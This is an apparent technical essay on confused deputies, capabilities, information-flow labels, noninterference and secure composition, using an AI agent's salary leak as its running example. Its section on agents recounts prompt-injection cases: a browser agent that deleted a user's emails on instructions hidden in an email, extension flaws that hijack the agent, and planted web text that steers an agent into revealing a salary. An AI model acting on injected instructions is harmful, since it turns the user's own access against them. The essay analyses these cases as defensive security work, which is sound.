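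The language has two versions. The access-control version checks the rule when code tries to write. The capability version checks earlier, preventing code from obtaining a write capability that it may not use. Both enforce the rule, but the capability version is stricter. It forbids every step that the access-control version forbids, and some that it allows. Suppose a program may write to location 1 but not to location 2, and it stores a reference to location 2 in location 1. The access-control version allows this because the program has only copied a reference. The capability version forbids it because a reference to location 2 would carry the right to write there.

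This confirms the argument about names and rights, although for an idealised system. The capability version checks every value against an explicit policy, whereas many object-capability systems have no separate policy and let anyone who has a reference use it.

To study confused deputies, Rajani and colleagues leave a gap in a program where an attacker can insert code. They then pick out the locations that the attacker wants to change. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, whenever it finishes, at least one of two conditions holds for each of those locations:

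- **No control:** the location would have ended with the same value whatever code the attacker had inserted.
- **Direct write:** the attacker's code could have left the same value there by running alone, with only the attacker's rights.

If the first condition holds, the attacker had no influence over the result, and if the second holds, the attacker did not need a deputy. The paper then gives four attacks, in each of which the deputy can write to a protected location but the attacker cannot.

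| Attack | What the attacker controls | Do capabilities stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Which location the deputy writes to | Yes |
| Copying | The value that the deputy copies into the protected location | No |
| Branching | A yes-or-no value that decides which of two numbers the deputy writes there | No |
| Stored reference | The value that the deputy writes using a capability already stored in memory | No |

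In the compiler attack, the attacker has to supply the write capability, which the capability version prevents them from getting. In the other three attacks, the deputy already has access to the capability, and the attacker only influences how the deputy uses it. The copying attack could represent a web server that puts a visitor's text into a database the visitor cannot write to. The server uses the correct capability on the correct database, and the damage comes from the text.

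Capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack in this language if, when the program starts, neither memory nor any code with rights the attacker lacks contains a write capability for a location the attacker wants to change. The proof shows that the deputy then never writes to those locations, so the attacker has no write to exploit.

Rajani and colleagues call these restrictions "extremely strong" and say they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The restrictions rule out even a harmless program that always writes the number 1 to a protected location. Hardy's compiler also violates them, because it has to write to its own files.

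The theorem makes one exception, for code that the designer has "endorsed" as deliberately acting on the attacker's input. A billing step could qualify, since users legitimately affect their bills by submitting longer programs. But the definition then excludes that step, so the theorem does not guarantee that the step calculates the bill correctly. The paper proves that labels which follow every value, including through branches, prevent all the attacks without these restrictions, apart from the same exception for endorsed code.

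Rajani and colleagues use their examples to correct the impression that capabilities make confused-deputy attacks impossible. But the strongest statement in *Capability Myths Demolished* covers only attacks in which the malicious party names the resource, and the 2016 results agree with it. One could argue that the web server in the copying example is not confused, because it uses its right for the intended purpose. That would change the name of the attack, but the visitor's text would still end up in the database.

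### One program with two capabilities

The theorems concern who can alter data, not who can learn it. The language lets code read through any read capability it holds. The salary leak was a failure of secrecy, but it involved the same kind of copying.

Suppose the company rebuilds its agent with capabilities. The program that prepares the summary receives one capability to read the salary spreadsheet and another to send messages to the distribution list. It has no ambient authority, and it needs both capabilities for its work. It reads the figures through the first and sends them through the second, and each capability permits the action it is used for. Neither capability restricts what the program may do with the figures between reading and sending them.

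*Capability Myths Demolished* discusses a similar case while answering a 1984 argument by W. E. Boebert. Bob has clearance for secret material and Alice does not. Bob may read both the secret memory area and the ordinary one, but he must not write to the ordinary one because Alice can read it. In Boebert's attack, Alice stores her own capability for writing to the ordinary area inside that area. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets where Alice can read them.

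Miller and colleagues answer that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so they can let Bob read data from the ordinary area without letting him pick up capabilities there. He therefore never gets the dangerous pair. This works because Bob was not supposed to have both, but it does not help with the summary program, which was. Splitting the program into a reader and a sender would not help either, for the same reason that stricter isolation of the tools would not.

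Capabilities do make the danger smaller and easier to see. A program that can send only to one list cannot send the figures to a stranger, whatever address someone gives it. A reviewer who lists its capabilities will also find *read* and *email* side by side, the forbidden combination from the closure example. But the reviewer cannot tell from the list whether the program will copy the salaries or only the benchmarks.

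### Agents acting on other people's text

An AI agent that works in its user's accounts often has broad ambient authority. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser agent that can read pages, type, click links and fill out forms "using your existing logins". The agent's clicks reach a website under the user's account, whether the user asked for them or a sentence in an email prompted them.

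When Anthropic introduced the agent as a pilot, it reported a case in which the agent followed malicious instructions in an email and deleted the user's emails "as requested by the security team". The sender had no permission to access the mailbox but had the authority to delete messages from it through the agent. Anthropic says its later defences stop this particular attack.

The case closely resembles Hardy's compiler, but not exactly. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that manages rights from several sources. Here the sender of the email supplied text but no rights, and the agent used the user's rights throughout. The case is therefore more like the three attacks that capabilities fail to stop.

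Capabilities would still help with some tasks. If the user had asked for a summary of the inbox and the agent had received only a capability to read it, no email could have caused a deletion. But if the user had asked the agent to clear out old messages, it would have needed a capability to delete them. A malicious email might then have influenced which messages the agent chose.

Developers can also make agents harder to mislead. Anthropic tested its models with attacks from professional red-teamers. Among attacks that reached the model, 3.8 per cent succeeded against Claude Opus 5 before Anthropic added further safeguards. With those safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These rates are low, but they come from one set of attacks, and Anthropic itself calls prompt injection "a moving target".

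### What MCP requires

The section on confused deputies in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), deals with a different problem. It discusses proxy servers, which stand between client applications and an outside service. These servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one service to act for them at another without sharing a password.

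Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how such a proxy can become a confused deputy. The proxy presents the same identity to the outside service for every client. When a user first consents, the service records this in a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and persuade the user to click a link. The service recognises the proxy's identity, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, so the attacker gets access that the user had agreed to give only to somebody else's client.

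The attack also works only if the proxy lets clients register themselves and does not get the user's consent for each one. The specification therefore requires the proxy to get that consent for every client. This addresses the same weakness that Hardy found, since the outside service could not identify whom the proxy was acting for.

Clients present tokens, which are digital credentials, with their requests. An MCP server must also reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must not forward a client's token to another service, because that service might wrongly treat the token as already checked by the server.

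Handles in the Model Context Protocol specification work in the opposite way to capabilities. A handle identifies something a server is keeping for a user, such as a shopping cart. It travels as an ordinary argument in a tool call, so an attacker might steal or guess it. Servers must therefore not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and the specification recommends tying each handle to a user. This stops a stranger from using a stolen handle, but it doesn't stop an agent misled by a malicious email, because the agent's call comes with the correct user's credentials.

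The Model Context Protocol also allows ambient authority. Its November 2025 version makes authorisation optional, and servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine are supposed to take their credentials from the environment. Local servers run with the same privileges as the client, a risk noted in the security guidance. So a server can comply with every rule about tokens and consent and still carry out a harmful request from a legitimate client.

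### Claude for Chrome

In another case involving Anthropic's browser agent, the misleading request came from another program. The agent, Claude for Chrome, is an extension, an add-on that runs inside the browser. The security company LayerX found that the extension trusted any script running on claude.ai without checking where the script came from, a flaw LayerX named ClaudeBleed. A second extension with no special permissions and no access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub account could put a script there and have Claude act in those accounts.

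According to The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine built-in tasks. In July another company, Manifold Security, reported that an extension able to run a script on claude.ai could still start those tasks by simulating a click from the user. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, most recent Google document and calendar. By default the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but users could turn that step off. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 with approval on and 9.6 with it off.

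The list of tasks was an improvement, since an attacker could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. But according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the change limited the possible requests without restricting who could make them. Hardy's proposed checks on file names had the same limitation, because BILL was a valid file name when it came from someone entitled to write to that file.

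Manifold had told Anthropic about the flaw on 21 May, along with a second, less immediate one that affected the approval step. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and later closed them. It said the first flaw belonged with the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", and that only the extension itself could set the option involved in the second. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in the version released on 7 July, eight versions after the one it first examined. It wrote in its report, which Malwarebytes quotes, that "the bypass is still six lines of JavaScript". The Hacker News inspected the July version and confirmed both findings. As of 14 July, Anthropic had neither released a fix nor responded publicly.

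GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported that Anthropic made the agent generally available in late August. Anthropic's announcement does not mention Manifold's finding. It describes a new safeguard that blocks any action that does not match the user's original request. That should help when a web page diverts the agent from its task. It would be less useful against a simulated click, because the task itself would be forged and the agent's actions would match it.

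Other companies' products have the same weakness. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that researchers had used one extension to take over AI features in five browser products. In some demonstrations, they reached files and sensors.

In November, Gal Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a more serious case. Dispatch, a Claude feature, let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even if the extension was installed on a different one. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its underlying design, because they also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

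## Information flow after access has been granted

A rule about who may read a file applies when a program opens it. By the time the company's summary program writes its email, the salary figures are ordinary values in its memory, and the rule no longer controls where they go. Sabelfeld and Myers point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003) that access control can keep data secret only if owners grant access solely to programs that will not leak it, and access control cannot identify those programs.

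### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. For instance, a firm might use an outside program to calculate its payroll. The operating system can keep the service away from the firm's other files, but the service needs the payroll data to do its job and might pass that data to the service's owner. Unlike a miscalculation, which leaves wrong output as evidence, a leak generally leaves no sign. Confining the service means preventing it from passing information to anyone except its caller.

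A service with access to a user's data could leak it to the service's owner by writing it to a file in the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. It could also hide a few bits in the user's bill, since the owner gets a copy. On some systems, the service can leak data with only permission to read a file, because no one can write to the file while another program is reading it. The service opens and closes the file in a pattern, which its owner can detect by trying to write to it.

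Lampson's simplest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He calls this rule "quite impractical" and proposes instead that a confined program may call another program if that program is either trusted or also confined. Under this second rule, if the salary agent's email tool is confined, it can't send anything to the distribution list. If it is trusted, it has to decide which texts may go out, so it needs information about what each text was made from.

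### Labels and the lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplies that information by giving every stored value a label. A → B means that information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. If a program computes a result from inputs labelled A and B, the result gets the label A ⊕ B, called the join. The arrow has to be transitive, so that if A → B and B → C, then A → C. The join has to meet two conditions:

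- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C.

The first condition makes a result at least as restricted as each of its inputs. Denning argues that adding zero to a number copies it, so a rule that allows the sum to go somewhere must also allow the number to go there. The second condition keeps the result from being more restricted than necessary. If both inputs may enter a place labelled C, the result may too, because a program could put the inputs there and combine them afterwards. If the set of labels is finite, has no redundant labels and includes a lowest label whose data may flow anywhere, these conditions make it a lattice.

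In the salary case, each label is a set of restrictions. A → B holds if B contains every restriction in A, and the join of two labels is their union. The distribution list has the empty label ∅ because some of its members are not allowed to see pay data.

| Step | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` returns the salaries | {pay} | allowed |
| `fetch_url` returns the benchmarks | ∅ | allowed |
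| `summarize` combines them | {pay} ⊕ ∅ = {pay} | allowed |
| `send_email` sends the summary to the list | {pay} → ∅ is false | refused |

A summary that rewords the figures is still blocked, because its label depends on its inputs and not on its text. If everyone on the list could see pay data, the list's label would be {pay} and the same email would go out.

Denning shows that a sequence of operations is secure if every operation in it is secure. Separate permission checks did not guarantee that the agent's four calls were secure together. In Denning's model, each step can be checked alone because the label records the relevant history.

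The second join condition also limits which policies the labels can express. Denning describes a database with one label for names, another for salaries, and their join for name-salary pairs. A user whose fixed label admits both names and salaries must also be able to receive the pairs. The lattice therefore cannot be used to give this user access to either list but not the two together, which is the kind of rule needed to forbid a combination.

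### Labels that list readers

Denning's labels suit an organisation with one authority that decides what is secret. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents labels for parties who do not trust one another. Each label names the data's owners and the readers each owner allows. Only readers allowed by every owner may see the data.

Suppose the company buys its benchmarks from a consultancy instead of taking them from the web. The labels might be:

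- Salaries: {HR: HR, directors}
- Benchmarks: {Consultancy: directors, managers}
- Summary: {HR: HR, directors; Consultancy: directors, managers}

The joined label keeps both owners and their separate lists of permitted readers. Only the directors appear on both lists, so the email tool may not send the summary to a mailing list that includes managers. HR can change that by adding managers to its own list, but it cannot change the consultancy's list. If the label had recorded only the result, "directors", nobody could tell later whose consent was missing.

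These labels can also protect both sides in Lampson's problem. In one of Myers and Liskov's examples, medical researchers run patient data through a statistics package that uses its author's private database. The researchers make the package a reader of the patient data but not an owner, so it can compute with the data but cannot release them. The result carries both parties' restrictions, and the researchers cannot read it until the package removes its author's restriction.

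### Implicit flows and covert channels

Copying a salary into an email is an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs when a secret affects which instructions a program carries out. In this program, `secret` is either 0 or 1:

```
x := 0
if secret = 1 then
    x := 1
```

At the end, `x` equals `secret`, although the program assigned only the constants 0 and 1 to it. A monitor that checks the inputs of each assignment finds no secret data in either one.

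The monitor could also label the program's current position, so that everything the program writes inside the `if` gets the secret's label. That works when `secret` is 1. When it is 0, the program skips the third line, `x` keeps its public label, and anyone who knows the code can infer the secret from the 0 in `x`. Halting the program at the forbidden assignment does not solve this, because an observer can tell whether it halted.

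Denning gives a program, devised by J. S. Fenton, that gets both values of a secret `a` past such a monitor:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| Secret `a` | `c` after the second line | `b` at the end | Label of `b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false, public | true | public |
| false | true, secret | false | public |

In each row, one of the two assignments does not happen, and the monitor does not detect the information that its absence conveys. A compiler can fix this by examining the branches that the program does not take, before the program runs. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a check simple enough to add to most compilers. The check works because secrecy depends on everything a program could have done, while a monitor observes only one run.

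Covert channels are harder to close. Lampson used the term for effects that nobody intended as a way to send information, such as how heavily a program loads the machine. Running time and power consumption can also carry information this way. Sabelfeld and Myers use the term more broadly, to include implicit flows. According to Lampson, a program can send data reliably through any effect on the system's performance, however small, though perhaps very slowly. The supervisor, the part of the system that runs the other programs, can hide the effect by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Denning's model does not cover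 covert channels.

### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism, so we need a separate definition of what they should achieve to tell whether they work. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed one such definition, noninterference, which requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see.

van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, state it for two users, High, who handles secrets, and Low, who must not learn them. The system is a deterministic machine, meaning that its state and the next action fix what happens. It starts in state s₀, and every action belongs to one of the two users. For a sequence of actions α, let s₀·α be the state after the machine performs α, and let purge(α) be the same sequence with all of High's actions deleted. Let out(s, a) be the output that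 the machine returns when a user performs action a in state s. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence α and every action a of Low's,

out(s₀·α, a) = out(s₀·purge(α), a).

For example, suppose High and Low share a disk with room for ten files, and neither user can open the other's files. When Low tries to save a file, the machine returns "saved" or "full". Let α be ten saves by High. Low's next save returns "full" after α, but "saved" after purge(α), which is empty. The machine fails the test even though its file permissions work correctly, and High could use these results to send Low a message. Giving each user a fixed allowance of five files removes the interference.

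Nobody can test every sequence of actions, since there are infinitely many. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) presents and proves the unwinding theorem, which lets a verifier check conditions on single steps instead. The verifier first groups states that look alike to Low. The machine satisfies noninterference if Low's actions give the same output in any two states that look alike, if the same action performed in two such states leads to states that also look alike, and if none of High's actions changes how a state looks to Low.

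Sabelfeld and Myers test a program that takes inputs and produces a result by comparing two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. The program passes only if an outsider cannot tell the runs apart. The salary agent would therefore pass only if the company could change every figure in the spreadsheet without changing the text of the email. Even mentioning that executive pay had risen slightly would normally make the agent fail.

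The 1982 definition of noninterference covers only deterministic machines. Researchers have since proposed several versions for systems that involve chance or unpredictable timing, and these do not always agree. Also, two machines that each satisfy noninterference may not satisfy it as a combined system when connected.

### Two harmless releases

Let h be a secret bit and k a fair coin toss independent of h. Their exclusive or, h XOR k, is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. One component publishes k, and another publishes h XOR k.

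| h | k | h XOR k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only k learns nothing about h, because each value of k appears once with h = 0 and once with h = 1. The same is true of someone who sees only h XOR k. A 0 in the last column could come from the first row or the fourth, and a 1 from the second or the third, with equal probability. But each pair of published values appears in exactly one row, so anyone who has both can find h, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

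Two reviewers could each check whether their component's output reveals anything about h, and both would correctly conclude that it doesn't. Denning's labels would initially prevent the problem, because h XOR k has h as an input and inherits its label. However, a reviewer who knows that the published bit is as random as a coin toss might well approve an exception. Both bits would then be public, and so would anything computed from them. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside the problem of inferring unauthorised information from authorised information, which they call the aggregation problem.

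Published statistics can also combine to reveal private information. A company might publish the average salary of its ten executives as £50,000 and, after hiring an eleventh, publish a new average of £52,000. If the other salaries have not changed, the new executive earns 11 × 52,000 − 10 × 50,000 = £72,000. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are logged can collect the whole number over several purchases.

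### Label creep and declassification

Labels tend to become stricter as data mix, which Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep. Suppose the salary agent's memory has a single label. Once the agent has read the spreadsheet, everything it writes is labelled {pay}, even an invitation to lunch. Tracking each value separately reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a result keeps the restrictions of all its inputs even if it reveals almost nothing about them. Sabelfeld and Myers judged labelling at run time too restrictive for general use. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, conceded that information-flow control "has been difficult to put into practice".

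Noninterference rules out publishing an average salary. It even rules out a login screen, because a user whose password is rejected learns that the guess was wrong. Useful systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate and authorised relaxation of a label. Myers and Liskov's password checker has to declassify its yes-or-no answer. They acknowledge that someone could find passwords by trying every possibility, and leave the programmer to decide whether one bit per attempt is little enough to release. The medical researchers face a similar choice, since publishing their results is safe only if the study has enough patients to hide each individual.

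The lattice can show that a release needs declassification, but not whether the release is wise. Sabelfeld and Sands sort the proposed rules for such decisions by *what* is released, *who* controls it, *where* in the system it happens and *when*. A rule that covers only one of these can leave the others unrestricted. The card-number rule limited what each purchase revealed but not who chose the digits. Similarly, if a rule permits only comparisons with a secret four-digit PIN, an attacker can still find the PIN in at most 10,000 guesses unless another rule limits the number of guesses.

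A common arrangement is to send every release through a trusted component called a downgrader. High may send information to the downgrader, and the downgrader may send it to Low, but High may not send it to Low directly. Ordinary noninterference cannot describe this policy because it requires Low's observations to stay the same when all of High's actions are deleted, which forbids Low to learn about those actions by any route. Rushby and others developed definitions that allow the indirect route, but even these may not require the downgrader to check what it releases. Van der Meyden (2012) notes in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* that one such definition accepts a downgrader that forwards High's email attachment to Low without opening it.

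### Secrecy and integrity

Hardy's compiler let a user who had no right to change the billing file determine what happened to it. This was a failure of integrity, and it revealed no secrets. Labels can address this kind of failure too, if they record how far to trust a value's source. Integrity rules can then keep out information from the wrong sources, much as secrecy rules keep information from reaching the wrong destinations. The parallel is inexact because a program can also damage integrity by miscalculating, without any outside influence.

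The original salary leak was a failure of secrecy alone, but one incident can involve failures of both secrecy and integrity. Suppose the company lets its agent publish the average pay of any group of executives relevant to a report. An attacker plants text on a web page that the agent reads for benchmarks, and the text leads the agent to choose a group of one. The agent then publishes an approved kind of statistic, which reveals that executive's salary to the attacker. The integrity failure is that untrusted text influenced the choice of group, and that choice caused the breach of secrecy.

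The company had authorised the release of averages, so a rule about secrecy alone would not address the cause. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a stricter requirement, robust declassification, under which an attacker who can influence the system must learn no more than one who only watches. The agent does not meet this requirement, because someone who only read its reports would have seen the average of a larger group. The company could have a person check each group and mark it as trusted. This step, called endorsement, does for integrity what declassification does for secrecy. The attack still works if that person approves groups without looking at them.

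## When secure components make a secure system

Spera's counterexample shows that safe components do not always make a safe system, but for some policies they provably do. Researchers have been identifying these cases since the 1980s, at first mainly for systems that handle classified data. Whether the system is safe depends on the kind of property the components have and on how the designer connects them.

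### One execution at a time

A trace lists a system's inputs and outputs during one execution, in order. Ordinary correctness properties are tests on single traces. For example, an email tool has the property "never writes to an address outside the approved list" if every trace it can produce passes that test.

Properties like this still hold after composition. In any composed system, the email tool produces only traces that it could have produced alone, given the same inputs. If none of the tool's traces contains a forbidden address, no other component can make it send email to one.

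In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) explains how far this reasoning extends. Alpern and Schneider had proved that every single-trace property combines a safety property (something bad never happens) with a liveness property (something good eventually happens). Abadi and Lamport then gave a general principle for composing components with such properties.

Many confidentiality properties concern the whole set of a system's possible traces, so Abadi and Lamport's principle does not cover them. One such property requires that any possible public behaviour can occur alongside any possible secret behaviour, so that nobody can infer one from the other. A system that can produce every conceivable trace has this property. A smaller system, whose only traces are those in which it repeats each secret input as a public output one step later, lacks the property because it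 leaks its secret inputs. But all its traces are also traces of the first system, so the smaller system would pass any test on single traces that the first one passes.

By the same argument, a programmer can follow a specification and still leak a secret. This happens when the specification allows a program to return either of two outputs and the programmer lets the secret decide between them.

McLean calls such confidentiality properties "possibilistic", because they ask which traces are possible and ignore how likely each one is.

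### McCullough's two counters

Deducibility security is a possibilistic property. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) defines it as the requirement that a public observer can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. Daryl McCullough, who co-wrote the report, had found that two components can each meet such a requirement but violate it when combined. His example uses two components, A and B.

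- Each component receives and sends secret messages, and nobody outside can predict how many it will send.
- At some point A sends B a public stop signal, and both stop counting at that moment.
- Each then publishes "even" or "odd", according to the total number of secret messages it has received and sent.

Suppose A runs alone and publishes "odd". It may have received no messages and sent one, or received seven and sent two. Any number of secret inputs is consistent with either "odd" or "even", so A is secure, and B is secure for the same reason.

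When A and B are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other. Secret messages from outside arrive only at A. If *x* arrive from outside and A and B exchange *m*, A counts *x* + *m* and B counts *m*.

| From outside (*x*) | Exchanged (*m*) | A publishes | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | even | even |
| 0 | 5 | odd | odd |
| 1 | 4 | odd | even |
| 1 | 5 | even | odd |

The two words differ exactly when *x* is odd, so an observer who sees different words knows that at least one secret message came from outside. The exchanged messages still hide each count on its own, but they appear in both counts and cancel out when the two are compared, much as the coin toss *k* did when one component published *k* and another published *h* XOR *k*. The example assumes that messages arrive instantly, so none is in transit when the counting stops.

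McLean calculates how much another version of McCullough's example can leak. Each component processes secret items. If it has no unfinished items when someone asks it to cancel its work, it publishes "nothing to cancel" half the time. If the component works fast enough, it is always idle when the request comes, so the public sees the message half the time regardless of the secret inputs.

When the two components are joined in a loop, each passes its finished items to the other, so a single secret item circulates forever and one component is always busy. The two then never both publish "nothing to cancel", whereas with no secret input they both do so a quarter of the time. A malicious program that controls the secret input can use this difference to send out about a sixth of a bit per attempt, although it could send nothing through either component alone.

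### Product, cascade and feedback

McCullough's example does not show which feature of the connection causes the leak. To find out, McLean separated three ways of joining two components:

- **Product:** the components run side by side and exchange nothing.
- **Cascade:** the first component's outputs become the second's inputs, and nothing comes back.
- **Feedback:** the second component's outputs also return to the first.

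He also compared several definitions of confidentiality. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) distinguish a security policy, which is a rule about what public users must not find out, from a security property, which is a precise definition of that policy. One policy can have several such properties, and they can behave differently under composition. The table shows whether joining two components that share a property always produces a system with that property.

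| Property | Requirement | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret history can occur with any possible public history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret inputs and outputs from a possible trace leaves a possible trace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Any possible secret inputs can occur with any possible public history, if secret outputs may change to fit | Yes | Yes | Depends on the system |
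| Generalized noninference | Deleting all secret inputs from a possible trace leaves a possible trace, if secret outputs may change to fit | Yes | Yes | Depends on the system |

The two counters have generalized noninterference. If one more message arrives from outside, A can still publish the same word by sending one more message. In a cascade, B receives that message and restores its own count by sending one more outside. With feedback, B's extra message goes back to A and changes A's count again. A then has to send another message, B has to send another in response, and this repeats forever.

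According to McLean, the general reason is that feedback rules out many of the alternative traces that possibilistic properties require, because each component's output has to be an acceptable input for the other.

The two properties that survive feedback, separability and noninference, have drawbacks. Separability does not let public events influence secret ones, so a system that satisfies it could not record public activity in an audit file and send the file out on a secret channel. Noninference survives every kind of connection but is too weak to prevent some obvious leaks. For example, a program could publish its secret input if it has one and a random value if it doesn't. This program satisfies noninference because deleting the secret from any trace leaves a published value that could have been random. But someone who sees it publish 1 knows that the secret was not 0.

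### Making feedback safe

McCullough's own solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reports that restrictive systems always form a restrictive system when joined. Johnson and Thayer later found that a weaker property, forward correctability, is enough.

Forward correctability limits when a component may adjust its secret outputs. If an extra secret input arrives immediately before a public input, the component must be able to hide the difference by changing only what it does after the public input. Counter B cannot do this, because an extra message just before the stop signal changes its count, and only another message before the signal could change it back. B therefore lacks forward correctability and the stronger property of restrictiveness, so neither theorem applies to the pair.

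Another approach is to change the connections between components. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and they gave a method for preserving it with feedback. According to Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002), the method adds a delay to every loop that carries secret events and holds them back until after the next public event. In the counting example, B's messages would reach A only after the stop signal. B would count them and A would not, so they would once again hide B's count.

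Zakinthinos and Lee later found that no delay is necessary if every loop contains at least three components. Mantel derives this from a more general theorem, whose proof requires that no event belong to more than two components. Without that condition, three components may not be enough. Suppose three counters form a ring with *a*, *b* and *c* messages on its links, *x* messages reach the first counter from outside, and one stop signal reaches all three at once. Their counts are *x* + *a* + *c*, *a* + *b*, and *b* + *c*. These add up to *x* + 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), so the three published words together reveal whether *x* is odd. The theorem does not cover this ring, because the stop signal belongs to three components.

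An agent and a tool form a loop of only two components, because the agent sends a request to the tool and receives its output. The result about longer loops therefore does not apply to them.

### Mantel's zipper

Before 2002, researchers had proved most of these results separately, using different techniques. Mantel showed that many of them follow from one lemma, which he compares to closing a zipper. It gives the conditions under which two traces, one from each component and each already adjusted to hide some secret, can be merged event by event into one trace of the whole system.

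The difficulty is that an adjustment in one component may disturb the other. There are three cases:

- If neither component's adjustments reach the other, the traces merge without further conditions.
- If adjustments pass in one direction only, the receiving component must be able to absorb extra secret events without changing its public behaviour.
- If they pass in both directions, both components must be able to do this, even when the extra event comes just before certain public events.

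Mantel also used the lemma to find a property that is weaker than forward correctability but is still preserved however components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee had stated that no such property existed.

The lemma also shows that some security comes from the way components are connected. A component that handles no secrets, or takes part in no public events, has most of these properties automatically. A designer can therefore attach an unverified program that might even be malicious to the secret side of a system, as long as the program cannot directly take part in public events. For some properties the program must also accept every input, because refusing one could send a signal.

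Mantel's less obvious case is a network in which adjustments never pass directly in both directions between any two components, and each component can hide whether a secret input occurred. The whole network then also meets some of the stricter requirements about secret events that come just before public ones, although nobody has checked any component for them. Components that handle both secret and public events still need verification, so Mantel recommends having as few of them as possible.

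### A gap in practical tools

Many tools that check programs for leaks enforce a more lenient condition, progress-insensitive noninterference. It lets a secret affect whether a program continues to produce public output, but not what that output contains, which makes programs with loops easier to accept. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, list six tools that enforce it, including JSFlow, Jif and SPARK Examiner. They show that two programs can each meet the condition on their own, yet their combination can fail it when they run in parallel.

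The first program reads a secret number and publishes 0 if the number is even and nothing if it is odd. The second program always publishes 1. The first passes because the secret affects only whether it publishes, and the second passes because it uses no secret.

When the two programs run together under a fair scheduler, each eventually gets its turn. The public may then see 0 followed by 1 if the secret is even, but sees only 1 if it is odd. The condition allows one output to stop earlier than the other, but these two differ in their first symbol, so the pair fails. Without fairness the pair would pass, because the scheduler could keep the second program waiting for ever.

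The first program already leaks on its own, since anyone who sees a 0 knows that the secret is even, and the second program adds nothing to what the observer learns. But suppose the second program instead publishes 1 only when the same secret is odd. It also meets the condition on its own. Together, the programs publish 0 for every even secret and 1 for every odd one, so the public always learns whether the secret is even or odd.

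The stricter condition, progress-sensitive noninterference, also forbids leaks through the absence of output. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that parallel composition preserves it, with or without fairness. It can fail if a component's output feeds back into that component immediately, but it holds if the messages are queued first. The guarantee requires every program to meet the stricter condition. In the original example, the program that always publishes 1 meets it, but the pair still fails the lenient one.

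Running programs one after another raises a similar problem. If a secret decides whether the first program finishes, it also decides whether the second one starts. *Theory Counterexamples*, part of a library of computer-checked proofs, proves that sequential composition preserves noninterference under the extra condition that any event that may affect whether the first program finishes must also be allowed to affect everything else.

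### What each component must promise

The theorem that cascades preserve all four of McLean's properties does not make the salary agent safe. The salary figures did move in one direction, from the file reader through the summariser to the email tool, but the agent's components do not meet the theorem's conditions. If we class the email tool's input as secret, the tool copies secret input into public output, so it is insecure on its own. If we class its input as public, the summariser sends secret output to a public input, which the side conditions of Mantel's lemma rule out. The company's reviewers had checked only permissions, so they would have missed both problems.

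In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component gets a contract that states what it guarantees and what it relies on other components to do. Secure Computing Corporation's *DTOS Composability Study* (1997), written for a project on a secure operating system, gives the example of a component that may rely on others to change lock-protected data only when the lock is clear. Reviewers check that the component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumptions about the others hold, and then check that those assumptions do hold. The project aimed to let engineers replace a component without repeating the whole analysis, provided the new one met the same requirements.

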